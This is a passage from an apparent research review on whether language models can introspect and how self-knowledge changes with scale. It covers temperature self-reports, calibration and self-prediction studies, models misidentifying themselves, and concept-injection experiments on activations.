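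In the first, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Its description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan note that some other steps can be read charitably. "Thinking about" elephants might correspond to activations that represent elephants' features, and the rhyme in the first two lines did influence the later ones. But they reject the example because they find it far more plausible that the model was imitating how human writers describe their work.

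The second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If the network gives token i a score z_i, the probability of picking that token is proportional to e^(z_i/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring token is about 55 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, it is only about 4 times as likely, so unusual words turn up more often.

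When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none, and some answers confused the setting with body temperature. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". Its judgments were not always right, and Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often they were.

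They accept this example because they can trace the causal chain from the temperature to the report. The temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model reasons from that style to its report. The model is unlikely to be imitating human introspection, since people have no temperature setting. It also could not have learned the answer in training, because the user sets the temperature for each conversation. But the causal chain runs through the model's own text, so the example fails Lindsey's internality criterion.

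### Doing better than an outsider

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects to the temperature example with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person correctly says they have a fever. A causal process links the fever to the report, but the person has only read an instrument that anyone in the room could read.

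Under a stricter proposed definition, introspection must give information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with a copy of the model and enough computing power could study its activations in detail. A model has privileged access if it can get this information with much less computation than the outsider would need.

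Song and colleagues first tested what the temperature reports depend on. They asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They used 21 temperatures from 0 to 2 and repeated each combination three times. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. So the causal link that Comșa and Shanahan rely on was weak in these models, and the wording of the request easily overrode it.

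In a second experiment, each model guessed the temperature behind its own sentence as part of the same reply, and other models guessed it from only the prompt and the finished sentence. Models judged themselves no better than other models judged them, and none of the guesses beat chance. The temperature example is therefore not evidence of privileged access. The result is weaker evidence that models lack such access, because a task on which no model beats chance cannot reveal much of an advantage. In principle, a model could have an advantage here, since it computes a probability for every token and could check how often its text contains tokens it had rated unlikely.

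Comparison with an outsider is also useful for testing other abilities, such as judging whether an answer is correct. A question about an obscure composer looks difficult to anyone, so a model that doubts its answer may be judging only the question's difficulty. Its confidence shows privileged self-knowledge if it predicts the model's errors better than another model can.

A larger model can report on itself more accurately without any privileged access, because it has more information about language models and draws better inferences from text. A test across model sizes should therefore compare each model's self-reports with reports about it from another model that is about as capable.

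### The missing subject

All these standards concern how information reaches a report. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, objects that the lightweight notion leaves out the subject who introspects. Introspection takes time and gives a subject knowledge of its own states, so the subject must last through the process. A fictional character's diary may read like introspection, but the character doesn't exist and so can't introspect. Even the philosopher Derek Parfit, who doubted that there is a self in the usual sense, thought that a person's survival requires the right causal links between earlier and later mental states, such as memories and lasting desires. In Zakharova's view, the conversation record that a chatbot rereads at each turn can't replace those links.

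Comșa and Shanahan anticipated part of this worry. They note that a model given another model's conversation would continue it as if it had been the speaker, so they asked for the sentence and the temperature report in a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity.

Zakharova argues that even if a brief subject is enough, a model that infers a temperature from a sentence can be wrong about whose temperature it is, because the sentence could have come from another system. The question "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" therefore makes sense for the model. A person may be mistaken about being hungry, but cannot sensibly wonder whether the hunger they feel belongs to someone else. Zakharova also argues that the lightweight notion covers too much, since a network of thermostats monitors its own states, adjusts them and reports them to the householder's phone,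 but does not introspect. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, likewise objects that Kammerer and Frankish's definition is too general.

If introspection requires a persisting subject, scaling alone is unlikely to supply one, because a large transformer connects the turns of a conversation in the same way as a small one. Attention draws on activations from earlier positions as well as on the words, but the text and the parameters determine those activations, so another copy of the model could reconstruct them from the transcript.

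The functional reply is that a system can have the useful abilities without such a subject. Kammerer and Frankish define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. They had already considered a related argument, that only a system with concepts of self and thought has genuine mental states to introspect. They answer that one can grant this and treat it as a point about words, because researchers could still study the functional ability under another name.

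This reply is enough for the question about scale, which concerns what models can do. A warning that an answer is probably wrong is equally useful whether or not a single subject persists between messages. But misidentification also matters in practice. If a model judges its temperature only from the text, an experimenter can replace its sentence with one that another model wrote at a different temperature, and the first model will report that temperature as its own.

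## What larger models know about their own knowledge and behaviour

The third premise of the argument for scale is that self-modelling is one of the abilities models gain as they grow. Most tests of self-modelling compare what models say about themselves with what they do. Larger models are better at judging whether their answers are right and at acting on facts from their training data. There is much less evidence that size gives a model knowledge of itself that a similar model would not have about it, and leading models of 2026 do not know which model they are.

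### Knowing when an answer is right

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) came close to testing the effect of size alone. It compared four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all pretrained on 850 billion tokens. Nearly all the tests used the models before any post-training, so differences in post-training could not affect those results.

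Kadavath and colleagues first measured calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. They sorted each model's predictions into ten equal groups by probability, then averaged the gap between the predicted and actual success rates. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, the gap shrank with model size in almost all cases. But when "none of the above" replaced the last option, even the largest model chose it too rarely, and its calibration became much worse.

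Good calibration on multiple-choice questions mostly requires knowledge of the world. In a test closer to self-knowledge, the models answered open questions and then estimated the probability that their own answers were true. Larger models were usually better at this. Answers that a model rated above 50% were right more often than its answers overall, and this difference grew with size, so judging improved faster than answering. The comparison may understate the trend, because small models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge, which means larger models had a harder task when judging their own.

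Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would get it right. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the fraction that were right as the target probability. They scored the predictions by how often a question the model could answer received a higher probability than one it could not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training on trivia, the largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on supplying the last word of a passage.

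On the three unfamiliar tasks, scores generally rose with model size. But more varied training also raised scores at a fixed model size. Training the 52-billion-parameter model on all four tasks raised its score on math word problems, which were not among the four, from 0.62 to 0.75.

A model's predictions of its own successes might reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two about equally capable models with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. The effect was small, so most of what the models had learned could have been about how hard the questions were.

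Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, found another limit to such training. They trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, a model's confidence tracked whether it was right. In other domains, it tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer. A model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 19 attempts out of 20 would then be very confident in that answer. Predicting its own consistency is a kind of self-knowledge, but it doesn't help a model detect the mistakes it makes consistently.

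Calibration can also improve with size when self-knowledge does not. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested families of small models on science questions and on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The models' median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% at every size. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy was closer to that level. A model that always claims to be 90% sure is off by 60 percentage points if it gets 30% of the questions right, and by 10 points if it gets 80% right. Its confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones in either case.

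That explanation does not account for all the earlier results. Kadavath and colleagues used the models' internal probabilities rather than stated confidence, and they found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks. Larger models also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which would be impossible if they had the same confidence in every answer. This form of self-modelling therefore does improve with size, at least between 800 million and 52 billion parameters.

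### Acting on confidence

A model that can judge its answers may still fail to use that judgment. Christopher Ackerman, in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted tests that psychologists use on animals, which cannot report their confidence in words. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The team tries to get as many questions right as possible, so the model should hand over the ones it would probably get wrong.

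Ackerman had already asked the models the same questions in an ordinary test. He measured how well a correct answer in that test predicted that a model would keep the question, after removing the influence of visible clues to difficulty such as topic and length. On a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, no result exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. For models whose probabilities for each option were available, Ackerman could also measure how uncertain the model had been in the earlier test. This uncertainty predicted the model's choices better, reaching a maximum of nearly 0.5.

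More capable and recent models did significantly better on three of the four sets, partly because their answers were more stable. On the questions they kept, models changed their earlier answer nearly 30% of the time, and weaker models did so more often. Leaving out those questions reduced the stronger models' advantage but did not eliminate it. Even so, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever scored higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone. Claude Opus 4.1, which is newer and from a higher tier, did poorly.

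Developers disclose few of these models' sizes, and newer models also have different data and post-training. Post-training appears to have made a difference. OpenAI's models nearly always delegated too few questions, and GPT-5 was the most extreme. A model that rarely delegates has little chance to show that it can recognise hard questions.

Kadavath and colleagues observed that post-training can obscure a model's self-knowledge. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, their models looked badly calibrated because their probabilities had become too extreme. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. On a question with two options, this lowers a probability of 99% to 86%. The post-trained models therefore still had much of the information about which answers were doubtful. If a large assistant is worse calibrated than a small one, the reason may be that they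 received different amounts of reinforcement learning.

### Predicting its own behaviour

A model can predict its own answers from general knowledge of how models behave, or from information that only it has. To distinguish the two, Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) asked models about hypothetical prompts, such as whether their answer would be even or odd if they were asked to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave them the actual prompts and checked whether their predictions were correct.

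Without special training, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 questions of this kind with the correct answers. On sets of prompts not in the training data, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. GPT-3.5 also improved but remained notably weaker.

In their main test, called cross-prediction, Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. If both models were relying on patterns in those examples, GPT-4o should have done at least as well, since it is generally more capable. But Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. In a further experiment, they changed a model's behaviour with training that included no questions about itself, and its predictions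 shifted to match the new behaviour.

These successes were limited to simple properties of short answers. Models could not predict features of long outputs like stories, and the training did not help them with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Llama may predict itself better merely because no other model in the test is as similar to it. GPT-4o, for example, differs from Llama in its training data and much else. If so, a model nearly identical to Llama would predict Llama's behaviour just as well, and Llama's advantage would not show that it has access to its own states.

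They tested this idea on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models included near-twins, trained in the same way from different random seeds. In the first of two experiments, each model saw pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Song and colleagues measured its preference in two ways:

Direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2"), when asked which sentence is better

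The direct preference measures how much more likely the model is to write one sentence than the other, on a natural log scale. It is 3 if the model gives the first sentence about 20 (e³) times the probability of the second. For the stated preference, the researchers asked each question twice, swapping the order of the sentences, and averaged the results to cancel out any habit of choosing the first option.

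If a model has privileged access to its knowledge of grammar, the preferences it states should match those measured from its own probabilities better than those measured from a nearly identical model's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one model's statements predicted the other's probabilities, and a model's statements predicted its own probabilities no better than this trend would suggest. Their second experiment, on word prediction, led to the same conclusion.

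Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters identified the grammatical sentence more accurately through their probabilities than through their answers to direct questions, while the opposite was true of larger models. Large models' answers also tended to agree better with the probabilities of large models in general. Song and colleagues suggest that larger models understand the questions better. Scale therefore made the models better at answering questions about grammar, but did not give them special access to their own knowledge of it.

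The two studies are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. Researchers could test whether the trained models' advantage at predicting themselves goes beyond similarity by taking two models that differ only in their random seed and training both to predict the first one's behaviour. If the first model were still more accurate, similarity would be a poor explanation for the advantage.

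Even a clear win would not show that a model monitors itself. A model could work out internally what its answer would be and then report whether that answer is even or odd. Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation and consider it a natural explanation of their results. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that self-simulation uses only the ordinary computation of an answer and needs no representation of that computation. In the paper's own experiments on introspection, a linear probe that read only the input embeddings, the numbers that encode the words of the prompt, matched the models' performance. Lindsey takes a middle position, that models do have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but that the experiments do not show any explicit awareness of their own processing.

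Models without special training do less well. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) includes a task in which a model must predict which of two equally suitable decision rules it would use. According to Lindsey, every model tested in that study scored only marginally above chance.

Ackerman got somewhat better results with a second game. He told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it to them, and asked for a different one. A model that can tell what it would have answered can avoid repeating that answer. As a control, he told the models that their earlier answer was lost and asked them to choose again. Newer and larger models were more likely to change their answers when told they were wrong, but even the best did so only about half as much as they should have.

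A model could also change its answers by guessing, picking implausible options or becoming more random. Among the models whose probabilities Ackerman could see, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did well on both question sets in ways these strategies didn't explain. Grok 3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 also changed their answers, but their probabilities became more spread out, so added randomness remains a possible explanation. Ackerman notes that the success of GPT-4o mini, a small model, where these two failed suggests that OpenAI's post-training played some part.

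Parameter count was a poor predictor of overall scores on Introspect-Bench, which Naphade and colleagues used to test ten models. Hermes 4 405B came last with 55.8%, while Llama 3.3 70B, with about a sixth as many parameters, came second with 66.7%. Different companies post-trained these two models, so this comparison does not show that greater size lowers scores.

Comparing models from one developer is a little more informative. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini on all four tasks, but by widely varying margins. It was nearly 11 points better at working out which of five similar questions had produced its reply, a task that rewards careful reading. It was only 0.3 points better at predicting the decision it would reach after reasoning.

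On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. This is evidence for some self-knowledge without special training, but the other models were not nearly identical to the ones they predicted, and that difference alone could explain the result.

Naphade and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2 could partly predict the outcome of its own reasoning about ethical dilemmas. Its predictions were closer than its snap answers to the decisions it reached after reasoning. But when they asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 for a prediction, its attention spread more widely over the dilemma in one of the later layers, and they conjecture that this leads to a broader and more careful analysis. If so, asking for a prediction may simply have helped the model think about the dilemma, and it would not have needed to know anything about its future reasoning.

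Another of their experiments suggests how ordinary training could teach a model to predict its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model of modest size, to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words. It could then say which word it was likely to start with, although it had never trained on questions about its own replies. It had learned to reuse the answer to a question when asked about that answer.

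### Knowing which model it is

With these abilities alone, a model would not know its name, its version or how capable it is overall. It would also need to know which of the many models described in its training data it is. Berglund and colleagues compare a model that lacks this knowledge to an actor with amnesia who reads a newspaper story about himself. He learns facts about the actor without learning that they are about him, so if the story mentions a medicine the actor must take every day, he will not look for it.

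Their experiments tested whether models can act on facts that appear in the training data but not in the prompt, one ability that such self-knowledge would require. They trained models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They then asked how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather. To succeed, the model had to answer in German, although the prompt never mentioned the language.

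After training on 300 copies of each chatbot description, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was at most 6% accurate. It scored 2% without this training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. Training on 300 paraphrases instead raised its accuracy to 17%. When the training data included paraphrases and some worked examples from other chatbots, accuracy rose with model size in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families. Even the smallest models could recite the descriptions, but they were worse than larger models at acting on them.

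This is one of the few size trends that researchers have measured within model families for an ability related to self-knowledge. Part of the trend reflects general competence, because small models were also worse at the tasks when the prompt contained the description. When models had to combine two facts, for example that a company called Latent makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, the best score was only 9%, from LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, ahead of the GPT-3 models. Because the prompt specified whom to imitate, the tests did not measure whether a model could recognise that a description was about itself.

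Real training data would make that discovery difficult because it describes many models, and some of the descriptions are outdated or wrong. Models can learn to handle unreliable sources to some extent. When one fictional news outlet was right 75% of the time and another 25%, GPT-3 learned to repeat the more reliable outlet's descriptions in 92% of cases.

Models are worse at going from a description to a name than from a name to a description. Berglund and colleagues found that training models on a sentence like "A is B" did not make them more likely to produce A when given B. A model might therefore learn that a certain version of Claude is good at a kind of task, observe that it is itself good at that task, and still not produce that version's name.

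In *LLMs don't know who they are* (December 2026), Variengien asked each of the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model it thought it was. Variengien left out the system prompt, the developer's instructions placed before a conversation, which normally tell the model what it is. The models could name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus for Claude).

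They also judged their own abilities poorly, and recent models underestimated theirs. Variengien asked models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and Haiku 5.5, one of its small, cheap models, gave similar estimates. If larger models knew their own abilities better, these two estimates should have been far apart.

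Variengien then gave models access to the web and let them write and run code to test themselves. Their estimates barely changed, and most of the changes came when a model worked out its training cutoff date and concluded that it must be a model released after that. This relied on evidence about the model's age, which anyone could use, rather than evidence from its own performance.

Variengien suggests that these self-descriptions come mainly from text about earlier models. A model may solve millions of very hard problems during reinforcement learning, but it seems to retain no knowledge of having done so. Its pretraining data, however, includes many discussions of what older models could do. That would explain why recent models underestimate their abilities, and why a strong model and a weak one trained on much the same text make similar estimates.

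The explanation fits the order in which developers build a model, because pretraining text is written before the model exists and so cannot include its performance. A larger network can learn more from the text about its predecessors, but the text contains no such facts about the network itself. Berglund and colleagues suggest that models will eventually learn which system they are as they grow. A model would then have to work this out from indirect clues, such as the date of the latest events it knows about.

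These are quick experiments on models from two companies, and some of the failures have other possible causes. Developers may reuse post-training data across tiers and versions, in which case a model would learn its family name and nothing more specific. A model may also lack the reference points to turn a few successful tests into a score on an unfamiliar index. If it solves nine coding problems out of ten, it can infer little about its rank unless it knows how other models did on the same ten.

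Still, a model can judge a single answer well without knowing its overall ability. When a prompt asks for a composer's birthplace, the computation that produces the answer also gives the model evidence about that answer. No single prompt draws on everything a model can do, so to estimate its general ability, it needs a record of its performance across many tasks. An ordinary language model has such a record only if its developers put it in the training data or the prompt, and a small model could learn from one too.

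## Whether models can notice changes to their own activations

A model's claims about its internal states are harder to check than its confidence, which researchers can test by marking its answers. If a model says that it is thinking about the sea, researchers have no independent record of its thoughts to compare with that claim. Lindsey addressed this by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking whether the model noticed anything.

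### How concept injection works

The first step is to find a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a concept. Lindsey picked 50 words at random, prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by each word, and recorded the activations in one layer just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for other words from those for each word left a vector for what was specific to it. For less tangible concepts, Lindsey compared two prompts that differed in one respect. For example, subtracting the activations for ordinary text from those for text in capitals gave a vector for "all caps".

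The second step is to add the vector to the model's activations while it processes a different prompt:

h′ = h + α·v

Here h stands for the activations at one position in the chosen layer, v for the concept vector and α for the injection strength. Lindsey added the vector from just before the question until the end of the reply, and left the activations unchanged in control trials.

In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The prompt is the same whether or not they inject a thought, so the model cannot find the answer by reading it.

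Three rates matter for scoring. The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model says it detects something, and the identification rate is the share in which it also names the right concept. The false-alarm rate is the share of control trials in which it claims to detect an injection. A model that always said "yes" would have a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

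Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept, since otherwise the model might have inferred the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters.

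### Results from Claude models

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, along with versions post-trained to avoid refusals. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of injection trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials.

The model therefore did not report most injections. Weak ones usually had no visible effect, while very strong ones produced garbled text or replies that were only about the concept. At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes denied detecting a concept that had influenced its reply. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

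Several controls address simpler explanations. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about the concept, so Lindsey tried a prompt that invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much larger than the concept vectors before the model noticed them at all, and even then it noticed only 9 of 100.

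One control gave weak evidence that detecting an injection and identifying it are separate abilities. Lindsey reversed the concept vectors, which left them with no obvious meaning. At a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the reversed vectors about as well as the originals, but it named apparently unrelated words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", which Lindsey suspects it made up.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best. Among the others, capability did not predict performance well. Some of the versions trained against refusals gave many false alarms, as did the models that had only been pretrained, none of which had more successes than false alarms. Lindsey concluded that post-training is key to bringing out the ability, but could not tell how much of the difference between finished models came from pretraining. The lead of the two Opus models is weak evidence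 that scale helps, because Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes and the models differ in many other ways.

Lindsey also tested whether models use introspection without being asked to. Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", into a model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Models usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect, so the model was apparently comparing the word with its own earlier activations. The effect was strongest in a layer just over halfway through the network, which suggests that it relies on a different mechanism from the one that detects injected thoughts.

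Lindsey also tested whether models could control their activations. Each model was told to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". All of them represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but the difference was typically larger in the older and less capable models. In the more capable Opus 4.1, the word's representation faded before the final layer, which determines the output, whereas in the Claude 3 models it was still present there.

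### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model may carry information about an injection even when it answers that there was none. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised for code. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply, then removed it before asking about the injection. The model could therefore detect the injection only through what its attention layers had stored from the earlier text. They measured the probability that the next word was "yes" rather than collecting written answers.

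When the prompt plainly described the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier activations, followed by the summary of Lindsey's paper. With this addition, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. These figures are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

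The document evidently helped the model use information about the injection. Injection multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it. If the document had only made the model more likely to say "yes" to anything, these two factors should have been similar. The result does not show how the document helped.

Filler text of the same length and texts about gardening and the history of human introspection all had little effect with this description of the experiment. But an accurate explanation was not essential. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried a vague question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". They scored each prompt by averaging the model's accuracy on injection and control trials, so guessing would score 50%. The vague question with meaningless filler scored 84%, while the accurate description with the explanatory document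 scored 70%. A prompt that wrongly said the researchers had retrained the model also did well with that document, so the model probably could not tell what kind of change they had made.

Among the larger models, the document raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 89% but lowered that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. A study that used a single prompt could therefore have ranked either model higher, depending on the prompt.

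Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also examined the activations between the injection and the answer using the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into next-word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In the 64-layer Qwen model, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Post-training may have caused this drop by teaching the model to deny having such abilities. The drop could instead come from pretraining, because text in which a language model reports on its own activations is rare.

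Part of the effect may come from the way an injection disturbs answers the model is unsure of. In the controls, injections hardly changed the answers to questions with obvious answers, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, it rose more on these questions than on the questions about injection.

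### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's combined measure cannot show whether a model detects an injection by recognising the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored detection and recognition separately. They tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (405 billion), on 821 concepts.

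Qwen3's detection rate reached 54% in its best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 14% of trials in any layer. Llama's best rates were 32% for detection and 13% for naming the concept. These detection rates are not comparable with Lindsey's 20%, which counted only trials where the model also named the concept correctly. The detection rates also exclude incoherent replies, which were very common at some strengths.

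Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen3 had only 30 control trials and Llama 50. A model with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each trial would give none in 30 trials about 21% of the time.

When the models named the wrong concept, their guesses had little to do with the right one. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen3's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen3's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the model had partly recognised an injection of "violin", one would expect guesses like "music" or "orchestra".

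Three further experiments separated detection from identification:

- Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the name of the concept they were about to inject. This clue raised Qwen3's identification rate by up to 18 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen3 began its reply. Its detection rate barely changed, but with injections into the later layers, it mentioned the concept much less often.
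- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

They propose that the model first detects something unusual without identifying what it is. The injection then keeps pushing the model to write about the concept, and if the push is strong enough, it eventually writes the right word. A correct name would then be a side effect of the injection, not a sign that the model had recognised the injected concept. Lindsey also thinks detection is what needs explaining, because models injected with a concept usually talk about it anyway.

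Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results complicate this account. Their Qwen model could often pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, even after they had removed the vector and reshuffled the list several times. A push towards writing "death" would not by itself make the model choose the right number. Under the best prompt, the model gave the right number an average probability of 89% for "death" and almost 100% for "programming", but it never identified "cats" or "bread". However, identification was best under a prompt where detection was no better than chance, which fits the view that detection and identification are separable. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them as such.

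Some of the detections in the large open models were also spurious. When Lederman and Mahowald asked about an injection into another model, the "yes" rate in many layers was as high as when they asked about the model itself. They therefore focused on layers where the two rates differed. Even at one of those settings, Qwen3 claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and it said "yes" 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often about injections into itself, so some effect remains, but a raw detection rate overstates it. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) attributes yes-or-no detection in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to a general shift towards "yes".

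### Internal tampering or a strange prompt

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone could not reproduce, and the report must come from a representation of those states as the model's own processing.

Two other kinds of introspection test did not meet the first condition. In one, designed by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. The model saw some labelled sentences and had to label new ones. A linear probe that read only the input embeddings did at least as well as the model, so the task did not require access to later activations. When Singh and colleagues based the groups on an activation direction unrelated to meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the larger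 group.

The other test, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), gave a model a false statement, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The model then had to predict how strongly the true and false answers featured in its own activations. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% to 57% for classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

Concept injection avoids this problem because the input is the same in every trial, and Singh and colleagues accept that it meets the first condition. They object that Lindsey's test contains only normal trials and injection trials. A model that detects any kind of irregularity would pass without identifying it as a change to its activations.

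The researchers therefore added trials in which they changed only the prompt, inserting a long passage that described the model as obsessed with a certain concept and required it to mention that concept in every reply. When Gemma 3 27B could answer only yes or no to whether there was an injection, it answered yes in 11% of trials with a real injection and 49% of trials with the altered prompt. It never answered yes when the researchers had changed nothing.

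Singh and colleagues then let models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no change. Under one wording of the question, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "No change" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Altered the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

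The model clearly responded to the injections, since it chose "no change" far less often after an injection. But it attributed the injections to the prompt almost as often as to its activations. Qwen3 32B, which had also passed the two-option test, mostly answered "no change" whatever the researchers had done.

This is good evidence that a model can pass Lindsey's test without knowing where a disturbance came from, but weaker evidence that models cannot know. Singh and colleagues used the settings at which each model detected injections best, which for the 80-layer Llama meant adding the vector in layer 2. An injection that early is close to a change in the input words, so it may be unusually hard to tell from an altered prompt. The models also did badly on trials they could have solved by reading, such as recognising a page of instructions to talk about sushi as a manipulated prompt, so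 they may just be bad at the task.

One of Lederman and Mahowald's controls also counts against the idea that models report any irregularity as an injection. When they replaced "Ok." with an out-of-place word but injected nothing, neither model reported an injected thought. But one odd word is a much milder irregularity than a page of obsessive instructions, and the two studies mostly used different models.

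### Open models and closed ones

Independent attempts to reproduce the effect disagree, sometimes about the same model. Lederman and Mahowald found it in Llama 3.1 405B, while *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure to reproduce it and tentatively attributes the ability to Anthropic's post-training of its largest models. Since the probability of "yes" depends heavily on the prompt's wording and the injection's strength and layer, a failure under one set of choices does not rule out success under another. *Introspection or entropy?*, another replication in open models, accepts that the models' reports are sometimes accurate and depend on the injected state, but argues that they fail Lindsey's other two criteria, which require that the causal path from state to report be internal and that the model represent the state before reporting it.

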